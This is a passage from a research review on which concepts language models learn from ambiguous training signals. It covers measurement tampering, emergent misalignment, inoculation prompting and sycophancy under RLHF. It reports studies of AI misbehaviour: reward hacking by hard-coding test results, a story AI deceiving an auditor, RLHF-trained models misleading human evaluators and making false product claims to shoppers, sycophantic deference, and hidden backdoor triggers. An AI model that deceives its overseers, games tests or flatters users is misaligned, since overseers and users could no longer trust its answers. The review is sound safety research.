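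*Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) extended the work of Lovering and colleagues to reinforcement learning, in which a model generates answers and training reinforces those that score well. The paper found that models trained this way also tend to rely on features that are easier to extract.

### Reward models that prefer familiar text

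In *Generalization Analogies*, Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) asked which concept a reward model learns when the intended one is "follows the instruction". They fine-tuned LLaMA-30B to pick the better of two responses on one kind of task, then tested it on another. They built their testbed, GENIES, from 69 such pairs of tasks.

In most of the pairs, the training and test tasks are just very different, and the models generalized well in many of these cases. A reward model trained on Python programming was 84% accurate on questions about US history. Training on easy visual puzzles gave 75% accuracy on much harder ones.

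Other pairs separate instruction-following from concepts that usually accompany it. In one test, the instruction forbids something, such as answering in capitals, but mentions a $100 reward for doing it. The models often preferred the disobedient response. A preference for truth doesn't explain the pattern either. The models preferred correct answers when the instruction asked for wrong ones, but on other tests they preferred common misconceptions and typical human reasoning errors.

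The probability the original model assigned to each response was a better predictor. Clymer and colleagues compared their reward models with a simple rule that always picks the more probable response. The reward models tended to do better on tasks where this rule did better (a correlation of 0.7). LLaMA-30B's choices matched the rule's on 70% of the test examples, but they were correct about instruction-following on only 66%.

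Clymer and colleagues found only a weak correlation (0.2) between the overlap in mistakes and how well the rule had worked on the training task. This gives little support to the obvious explanation, that the reward models learned to look for probable responses because these were usually right during training. Clymer and colleagues suggest instead that features common in pretraining text, such as a helpful or agreeable manner, are more salient, but they consider their evidence for this weak. Their suggestion fits the findings of Lovering and colleagues, but GENIES has no separate measure of how easily a model can extract such features.

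Larger models did no better on the tests designed to separate the concepts, and their mistakes overlapped more with the rule's. If these results carry over to raters, we can't rely on larger models to learn the intended concept.

Clymer and colleagues also compared training methods on the 15 pairs that standard fine-tuning handled worst. They measured improvement over the simple rule as a share of what the model could achieve. On this measure, fine-tuning scored 4% and the best method, which uses a single direction in the activations, scored 12%, against a ceiling of 48%. The comparison is somewhat unfair to fine-tuning because it uses pairs on which fine-tuning had failed. Even the best method did about as well as guessing, or worse, on 6 of the 15 pairs.

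### What the sensors show and what happened

The training labels in GENIES were correct, but *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) studied labels that a rival concept fits better than the intended one. It turned the diamond puzzle from the second section into short Python programs. Each program starts with a diamond in a "vault". A protector and a robber run commands that change the vault, and three sensors then check its shine, its hardness and whether its description includes the word "Diamond". Some programs remove the diamond and rewrite the sensors so that they still report one.

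The model's only inputs are the programs and the sensor readings. On 5,000 trusted examples the sensors are always right, so "the diamond is there" and "the sensors report a diamond" fit the labels equally well. On 20,000 untrusted examples, "the sensors report a diamond" fits the labels better. All three sensors report a diamond in half of the untrusted examples, and the diamond is missing in one fifth of that half. The trusted and untrusted examples therefore resemble the rater's easy and hard questions.

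The researchers first trained the model to predict the sensors, which gives it a prominent representation of the rival. They then tried several ways to find the truth. One of them, probing after concept erasure, is meant to reduce the rival's salience to zero. It removes the direction that separates the model's average activations when all the sensors report a diamond from the average when they don't, then fits a new probe on the trusted examples.

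A calculation with invented numbers shows why this can help and why it is difficult. Suppose the diamond's presence shifts the activations by 1 along one direction, and a positive report from the sensors shifts them by 3 along a perpendicular direction. A probe that points from the average trusted negative to the average trusted positive mostly follows the sensors, and real and faked diamonds differ by only 0.32 along the probe's direction.

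| | Gap between real and faked diamonds | Gap between trusted positives and negatives |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary probe | 0.32 | 3.16 |
| After erasure, 20% of positive reports faked | 0.97 | 0.19 |
| After erasure, 50% of positive reports faked | 0.99 | 0.49 |

Erasure makes real and faked diamonds much easier to tell apart. But because the sensors are usually right, the direction that erasure removes also contains much of the information about whether the diamond is really there. The trusted examples then provide only a weak signal for fitting the new probe, and noise can easily obscure it. The signal is stronger when more of the positive reports are fake. In the actual experiments, erasure also worked best relative to the other methods when fakes were common.

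Four methods, including erasure and a probe for the kind of activity that makes sensors disagree, beat the simple baselines on the diamond programs. Roger and colleagues built three other datasets. In one, an AI in a story has a profit target and may deceive its auditor. A probe trained on correct labels was nearly perfect, so the information was there, but none of the methods came close to that. Probes trained only on the trusted stories scored well below 0.5, so they tended to rank faked success above real success. On a dataset of computer programs that might pass their tests without being correct, no method was much better than the baselines, though the model was also poor at predicting the test results.

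So making the rival less salient changed what the probe learned only some of the time. The experimenter can do this without knowing how the tampering works, but needs labels for the rival, which the sensors provide, and some examples on which the sensors are known to be right. A company with a fallible rater has both if it can tell which questions are easy.

### Removing a direction during training

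Erasure affects only the probe and leaves the model unchanged. Concept ablation fine-tuning (Casademunt and colleagues) instead removes the directions for an unwanted concept while the model learns. If the model can't use those directions, training should push it to fit the labels in some other way. *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) lists the method among those that intervene on activations during training. Someone must first choose which directions to remove, and the wrong choice could do harm.

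A direction identified as "misalignment" in one setting may not be the right one to remove in another, as an experiment on emergent misalignment shows. In emergent misalignment, a model fine-tuned on narrowly harmful data becomes malicious in unrelated situations. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Olmo model on bad medical advice, after which 4.5% of its answers to a set of general questions were misaligned. Removing the direction that they had identified as misalignment in this model cut the rate to 1.3%. When they instead removed from it a direction found in the same way in a copy fine-tuned on insecure code, the rate rose to 15.3%. They removed these directions after training, so this isn't a test of concept ablation fine-tuning.

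### When the general concept is easier than the narrow one

A model trained on bad medical advice could learn either "give bad medical advice" or "be malicious", since both fit the data. Learning the broader concept is an example of emergent misalignment. Soligo, Turner and colleagues compared narrow and general solutions of this kind in 2026, and argue that broad misalignment is easier to induce than misalignment limited to one task. Tan and colleagues similarly suggest that models generalize broadly because the general solution is more stable. If so, training favours the concept that is easier to learn, which in this case is an unwanted one.

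Li and colleagues doubt that the model simply adopts a general concept of malice. Before training, they measured how close 822 test prompts were to the training data in the model's activations. After training, the model gave more malicious answers to the closer prompts, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and malice across 12 combinations of models and datasets. When they instead told a model to be evil, its malice had no consistent relationship with distance. The same harmful content caused about half as much misalignment when written as code as when written as advice.

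For three of the four training datasets, though, the closer prompts were also more open-ended, which gives a model more opportunity to say something malicious. This wasn't true of the insecure code, where distance still predicted malicious responses. So a model may learn something between the narrow concept and the general one, and a measurement made before training can partly predict how far what the model learns will spread.

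### Naming the unwanted concept in the prompt

Inoculation prompting, which two groups published in October 2025, is the clearest way to change which concept a model learns without changing the answers it trains on. Researchers add an instruction asking for the unwanted behaviour to the training prompts, then leave the instruction out when they use the model.

Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters, then gave it ordinary requests in English.

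| Instruction during training | Later answers in Spanish | Later answers in capitals |
|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | Yes |
| "You always speak in Spanish." | Almost never | Often |
| "You always capitalize your responses." | Yes | Almost never |

The training answers were identical in all three cases. The instruction to speak Spanish also made GPT-4.1 learn capitals less well, so the effect was slightly less selective than it appears in the table. This didn't happen with a smaller Qwen model.

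The instruction makes Spanish more prominent, yet the model learns it less, which at first seems to contradict the salience explanation. Tan and colleagues explain that the instruction makes the Spanish answers less surprising, so training changes the model less. When a model gives a word in a training answer probability *p*, training raises that word's score by an amount proportional to 1 − *p*. If an instruction raises the probability of a Spanish word from 1% to 95%, 1 − *p* falls from 0.99 to 0.05. Capitals are still surprising, so the model still has to learn those.

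A concept's prominence can therefore have opposite effects, depending on whether the model is already acting on it. Training can easily fit the labels by teaching the model to use a prominent concept, but there is little left to learn if the prompt already makes the model use it. This also explains why the result was different when Burns and colleagues ended every prompt with the supervisor's label. The added label didn't tell the student to agree with the supervisor, so the student still had to learn to copy it, which was very easy.

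Tan and colleagues also changed what the instruction meant to the model. They first trained Qwen to answer in Spanish when told "You are Bob" and in capitals when told "You are Alice". "You are Bob", which had not worked as an inoculation against Spanish before this training, then worked about as well as the explicit instruction. "You are Alice" had a weaker effect on capitals. This is one of the best causal tests in this area, because changing an association inside the model changed what it learned from the same answers. But it involves only two simple habits and one small model.

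### Inoculating against a user's opinion

In the other *Inoculation Prompting* paper, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested more realistic rival concepts. In one experiment, a user proposes a solution to a maths problem, and the model learns to agree and then solve the problem. The user is always right in training, so "this is correct" and "the user thinks this is correct" fit equally well. Without inoculation, Gemma 2B, a small chat model, also learned to agree with wrong solutions. Most prompts that told the model to treat the user as correct reduced this, but they usually lowered accuracy slightly. The wording mattered a lot. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than the same sentence beginning with "Respond".

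In another experiment, restaurant reviews that mentioned the ambiance always had high ratings in the training data, and other reviews always had low ones. A model that had learned this shortcut did badly on test reviews with the opposite pattern. Telling the model during training to give higher ratings to reviews that mention ambiance recovered most of the lost accuracy. Instructions that named the wrong concept, such as food or shoe size, were much less effective.

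The researchers also trained Qwen2-7B, a base model, on programming answers that passed the visible test by hard-coding the expected result. With two of four inoculation prompts, the model became better at writing correct programs than it was before training, even though every training example was a cheat. Presumably it learned the format and syntax from these examples without learning to cheat as much.

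If inoculation works by making the unwanted behaviour less surprising, prompts that produce more of that behaviour before training should work better. In four tests, Wichers and colleagues found correlations of 0.57 to 0.90 between how much of the behaviour a prompt produced before training and how well it worked as an inoculation. But none of their prompts made the base Qwen model cheat before training, and some still worked. The prompts may have made cheating more likely but still too rare to appear in the samples, or something else may contribute to the effect. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) cites Riché and Warncke, who attribute part of the effect to using any fixed prompt in training and then removing it. This can't be the whole explanation, since unrelated instructions did much worse in both of the original studies.

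### What inoculation leaves behind

According to *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, Anthropic has reported using inoculation on two of its models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. The paper also cites a finding that inoculation only partly protects against reward hacking when a model is trained with reinforcement learning. In reward hacking, a model finds ways to score well without doing the task.

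An inoculated model still learns the unwanted behaviour to some extent, but mostly shows it in certain contexts. Tan and colleagues found that telling a model inoculated against insecure code "You write secure code" could bring back broad misalignment. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), which inoculates earlier in training and uses an invented word as the label, found a similar effect. Mentioning a quarantine in the prompt raised misalignment from 0.21 to 0.51 on one set of tests and from 0.17 to 0.37 on another. A company's model might therefore answer truthfully by default but go back to pleasing the rater when a prompt resembled the training instruction.

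In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) reduced such leaks by adding a few clean examples, which show the wanted behaviour without the unwanted one. They gave these examples a variety of ordinary prompts, repeated them until they made up a quarter of the training, and inoculated the rest. In all six setups, which included sycophancy and dangerous medical advice, the unwanted behaviour appeared less often under unrelated prompts than with standard inoculation. On average, the models also kept more of the wanted behaviour. Clean examples made up 5% of the original data, but repeating them reduced leaks about as much as using five to ten times as many different ones.

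Part of this improvement comes from evidence rather than salience, because the clean examples show that the two behaviours don't always go together. But the prompts also matter, since the results were worse when the researchers repeated the same clean examples just as often but inoculated all of them.

### How much the experimenter has to know

All of these methods need some information about the rival. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) tested how much information inoculation needs, using models that pick up a hidden preference for an animal from another model's outputs. Inoculation worked better the more precisely the prompt named the preference, and vague prompts failed. The paper warns that precise naming may be impossible when nobody knows what form a model's misalignment takes. Rewording the training prompts didn't require this knowledge, but had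 a weaker effect.

A general description is sometimes enough. Tan and colleagues trained a model on data with a hidden trigger, a string of characters that made it misbehave. They largely stopped the trigger from working by telling the model during training that it was evil when the prompt contained "an unusual token", without naming the token. The instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" also reduced the misalignment caused by training on three quite different datasets, including one that contained only odd tastes in art and music.

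Even when the rival concept is known, finding a prompt that elicits it can be hard. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) found that prompts asking for harmful advice often failed to produce it, perhaps because the models refused. The paper proposes using adapters, small sets of extra parameters, instead of prompts.

In the rater's case, the company at least knows what the rival is, and could tell the model during training to write whatever the rater would approve. None of these studies tried this with real human ratings. Clean examples would be harder to get, because separating truth from approval requires hard questions on which someone knows that the rater is wrong. If the rater chose the clean examples, the most convincing wrong answers would be the most likely to get through. Dymkiewicz and colleagues found that mistaking a bad example for a clean one made leaks considerably worse, while the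 opposite mistake did little harm.

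## Models trained on human approval

In most of the experiments so far, researchers planted or chose the rival concepts. In commercial assistants, the training method supplies a rival to "true", namely "the rater approves". In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train the assistant to score well with a reward model, also called a preference model, which predicts which of two replies people will prefer. This training rewards truth only to the extent that raters notice it and care about it.

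If truth is salient enough, an assistant trained on human approval should stay truthful even where raters would prefer something else. Most of the evidence comes from studies of sycophancy.

### What raters reward

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The assistants praised an argument more when the user claimed to like it. They often changed correct answers when the user wrote "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", and Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions. When the user credited a famous poem to the wrong poet, the assistants often repeated the error, although they could name the right poet when asked.

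To test whether ratings might be responsible, the researchers took 15,000 comparisons from a public Anthropic dataset. GPT-4 described how the two replies in each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, and a statistical model predicted the rater's choice from those features. It was right 71.3% of the time on new pairs, about as often as a large preference model trained on the same data. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features. But raters were also more likely to choose a truthful reply, and no single feature changed the odds much.

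Agreeing with a user who is right isn't sycophantic, though. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) accounted for this in *From Preference Data to Personalization* when they used a language model to grade replies in three sets of human ratings. They subtracted the share of pairs in which the preferred reply was less agreeable from the share in which it was more agreeable.

| Dataset | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
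|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's crowdworkers | +10.6 points | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

So raters favour agreement only slightly overall, and often where agreement is appropriate. This weakens the simple explanation that people teach models to flatter them. But as Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out, a model could still learn to associate agreement with reward generally, even from raters who were rewarding only accuracy. When most users are right, "agree with the user" and "be accurate" fit the ratings about equally well.

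Who rates the replies also matters. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, conjecture that people who rate replies to their own prompts will reward agreement more, because they share the misconception in the prompt. Chatbot Arena's voters write their own prompts, and its figure for invalid moral claims is by far the highest, but the datasets differ in many other ways.

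### Raters who can't check

Sharma and colleagues also studied cases where raters struggle to recognise the truth. They collected 266 misconceptions and had a language model write a reply to each one that corrected the user and explained why. They compared this with the most persuasive sycophantic reply they could produce, using a preference model to choose from 4,096 attempts. Crowdworkers without internet access usually preferred the correction, but less reliably for harder misconceptions. On the hardest ones, the preference model used to train Claude 2 chose the sycophantic reply 45% of the time.

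That preference model also provides some evidence for the salience of truth. Although it had learned largely from human ratings, it selected more truthful replies when Sharma and colleagues began the conversation with a short request for truthful answers.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) tested the effects of training a model on this kind of approval. In one task, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model answered a question about a long story and argued for its answer. One version was trained against a reward model built for this task, and another against a general reward model based on Chatbot Arena votes. In the other task, a small coding model wrote programs and was rewarded when they passed the two simplest tests, because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

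Human evaluators then judged answers from before and after training. They had three minutes for each story question and ten for each program, and earned more for correct judgements.

| Task | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers that evaluators accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Story questions, task-specific reward | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Story questions, general reward | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
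| Programming | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Evaluators approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the models' answers after training, but the answers were hardly more likely to be correct. With the task-specific reward, evaluators did worse than chance. The trained coding model's incorrect programs were harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often.

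A serious flaw in the story experiments weakens this seemingly strong evidence for the rival concept. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the reward model never saw the stories. The model in training saw only the beginning of each one, which left out the information needed to answer 86–88% of the questions. It could therefore hardly have learned to answer correctly, and the reward model could not have distinguished correct answers from wrong ones.

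Chandna and colleagues reran the version with the general reward, using a newer Llama model and giving both models the full text. This time, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the stories short again but kept their other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. They didn't repeat the human evaluations or rerun the other two experiments. About a third of the programming problems were also cut short, so those results may be exaggerated too.

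The original story result is therefore weak evidence about which concept a model learns when it has access to both. The rerun is stronger evidence, and it is encouraging, because a reward based on ordinary human preferences taught the model to answer correctly. But the reward model also had the story, so it could check answers against it.

*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama-3-8B as an assistant that helped shoppers choose between products. The model had a table of each product's features, while the shoppers saw only the prices. Researchers then trained the model to maximise shoppers' immediate satisfaction.

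| What the table showed about the requested feature | False or unsupported claims that the product had it |
|---|---|
| The product lacked it | 11.8% → 67.9% |
| No information | 20.9% → 84.5% |

When Liang and colleagues asked the model separate multiple-choice questions about the products, its answers changed much less than its claims to shoppers did, which suggests that it could still identify the facts. This evidence is limited because the model is small and its answers are outputs, not direct measurements of its activations. Even so, training for approval moved the model's claims away from the truth, although the truth was written in the prompt, which should make it about as salient as possible.

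### Why stronger optimisation can favour approval

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia explain mathematically when training on ratings increases sycophancy. In an idealised version of RLHF, the probability of each reply after training is proportional to

original probability × exp(β × reward),

where β measures how hard training pushes for reward and away from the original model. If agreeing with a mistaken user always scores one point more than correcting them, the odds of agreement are multiplied by exp(β). A model that agrees 10% of the time before training then agrees 23% of the time at β = 1 and 69% at β = 3.

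If the model initially favors the truth, this is delayed but not prevented, much as in the earlier calculation with bits. A model that initially agrees only 0.1% of the time agrees 2% of the time at β = 3 and more than 50% of the time at β = 7. More training of the same kind makes the model more truthful only if truthful answers also get more reward.

A higher average score for truthful replies may not be enough, because strong optimisation depends heavily on the highest-scoring replies. Suppose corrections always score 1 and agreeing replies usually score 0, but one agreeing reply in a hundred is persuasive enough to score 4.

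| Strength of optimisation (β) | Agreement always scores 1 point more | Agreement usually scores less, with rare persuasive exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 23% | 6% |
| 2 | 45% | 32% |
| 3 | 69% | 90% |

In the last column, the model becomes more truthful under mild optimisation but much less truthful under strong optimisation. A developer who tested the model at β = 1 would see sycophancy falling and might reasonably, but wrongly, expect further training to help.

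The researchers tested how often public reward models score agreement above correction, using factual questions on which a user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's answer. They scored 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each prompt. The agreeing replies had the higher average score on about 30–40% of the prompts. The researchers then had a model write several replies to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more replies increased sycophancy on the prompts where agreement had scored higher and reduced it on the rest.

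For most of these prompts, then, optimising for approval also favoured the truth. The overall effect depends on the mixture of prompts and on the method. Sharma and colleagues found that a model was less likely to repeat a user's mistake about a poem when Claude 2's preference model was used to pick the best of up to 32 replies, but more likely to do so when it was used for reinforcement learning.

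### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, a change in the reward apparently had this effect in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. On 24 April, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. In response, OpenAI had changed the model's standing instructions by Sunday 27 April, and it began restoring the previous version the next day.

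OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives a preliminary explanation. The GPT-4o update combined several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. If so, GPT-4o's earlier behaviour depended partly on the main reward signal, and the salience of truth alone was not enough to maintain it.

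The checks before release had a similar weakness. The update did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, but none of them measured sycophancy. The small group of users who tried the update liked it, but a trial that measures whether people like a model can't reveal that it has become sycophantic. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions and released the update.

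The episode shows that sycophancy can increase in a widely used assistant, but we can't tell how much the thumbs-up ratings contributed, because OpenAI made several changes at once and published no measurements of their separate effects.

### Sycophancy before any ratings

Most accounts attribute sycophancy to human ratings. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Don't Blame The Preferences* by following three open models through each stage of training, including pretraining, fine-tuning on example conversations, and training on preferences between replies. At each stage, three tests measured whether a model abandoned correct answers under pressure, shared the user's opinions, and protected the user's self-image.

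The models were already about as sycophantic after training on example conversations as they were at the end of training. Preference training increased sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. The largest later increase, 11.7 points on the opinion test, came when one model, OLMo 3, was rewarded for verifiably correct answers rather than for human approval.

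The pretrained models were also quite sycophantic. They abandoned correct answers in 59–78% of cases, although these figures are less reliable because the models produced more garbled replies. This counts against the claim that pretraining makes truth more salient than competing concepts. People may go along with each other often enough in human writing that models learn to do the same before anyone rates their replies.

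Ratings may still have had an indirect effect, since larger models trained on human preferences had written many of the example conversations. Yang and colleagues couldn't trace any such influence because those models' developers haven't released the training details. In all three open models' preference data, the preferred replies also activated a direction associated with sycophancy more strongly than the rejected ones did.

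### What happens inside a model that gives in

When a model gives a sycophantic answer, it may have the right answer and not give it, or the user's opinion may have changed what the model works out. The probing studies described earlier gave conflicting results. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (Chen, Ying and colleagues, 2026) went further by changing the activations and seeing how the answer changed. It used three open models and questions that each model answered correctly until a user suggested a wrong answer.

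They ran each question with and without the user's opinion, then copied activations from the run without the opinion into the run with it, one layer at a time, to see where this restored the correct answer. In Llama-3.1-8B, the opinion began to have an effect at around layer 12, but the model didn't retrieve an answer until layer 17. A few attention heads in the earlier layers carried the opinion. Switching them off removed most of the sycophancy and barely affected accuracy on ordinary questions.

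The knowledge was still in the model. But the heads that normally retrieve the right answer retrieved the user's answer instead, so the model was not simply working out the truth and then hiding it. When the user only asked "Are you sure?", different heads suppressed the original answer. *Gotta Catch them all* (Jain, Yost and Abdullah, 2026) also argues that sycophancy isn't a single tendency. It distinguishes three hypothesised kinds that produce very similar text but are easy to tell apart in the model's activations.

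Models that reason in writing sometimes state the right answer and then give the user's wrong one. In an example from *Internal Reasoning vs. External Control* (2026), GPT-5.1 did a sum correctly and noted that the user's figure of 19 was 3 too high. The model then reasoned that the difference was probably a fee for shopping bags, and answered 19. *Sycophantic Anchors* (2026) found that activations during such reasoning predict how strongly a model leans towards the user's answer at each step, and suggested that the correct answer is being suppressed.

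None of this shows that the model gives in to win approval. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) tested that idea in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, using two versions of GPT-5.6 as well as Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5. They told the models that only accuracy counted, and that either the user or only a private grader would see the answer. The user's wrong suggestion had about the same effect whether or not the user would see the answer. The models were also more likely to adopt a wrong answer from an expert or a textbook than from the user.

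The researchers conclude that this kind of sycophancy comes mostly from models treating the user's opinion as better evidence than it is. This counts against the idea that the models are consciously trying to please the user, but ratings may still have shaped them. If training rewarded deference in every conversation, a model could learn to defer whether or not the user was watching.

### Two ways to read the record

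On a hopeful reading, models trained on human approval are fairly truthful given how flawed the ratings are. Raters make mistakes and have a mild preference for agreement, yet assistants still answer most ordinary factual questions correctly. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia tested prompts that each contained a user's mistaken opinion or an unfounded challenge, and the reward favored correction on most of them. Preference training often left sycophancy unchanged or reduced it. Chandna and colleagues' model became much more accurate when trained on a reward derived from ordinary users' votes. We would expect all of this if truth is easy for pretrained models to learn and raters' mistakes act as noise.

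The other reading is that assistants are truthful where raters can check. There, "true" and "the rater approves" usually lead to the same answer, so a model that had learned only "the rater approves" would look just as honest. The failures are concentrated where checking is hard, as with difficult misconceptions, complicated programs and products whose features the buyer can't see. Researchers also need to know the right answer to score a test, so their tests leave out questions that nobody can check.

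The second reading explains more of the cases where the two concepts differ. For example, Liang and colleagues' shopping assistant had the facts but still learned to please. But most of those cases involve small models that researchers trained heavily on a single, easily exploited reward. Developers of large assistants combine many rewards, some of which target sycophancy directly, so training these assistants on human approval may not have the same result.

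Comparing released assistants can't isolate the effect of salience, because their developers change the pretraining, the ratings and the targeted fixes all at once. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad found that Opus 5 adopted a user's suggested answer 21% of the time and Sonnet 5 did so 78% of the time. When the suggestions came from a source described as trustworthy, the rates were 27% and 98%. Half of all the suggestions were correct, so Opus 5's lower rates may reflect a general resistance to suggestions rather than a more salient concept of truth. The comparison can't show whether pretraining, human ratings or a deliberate fix produced any such resistance.
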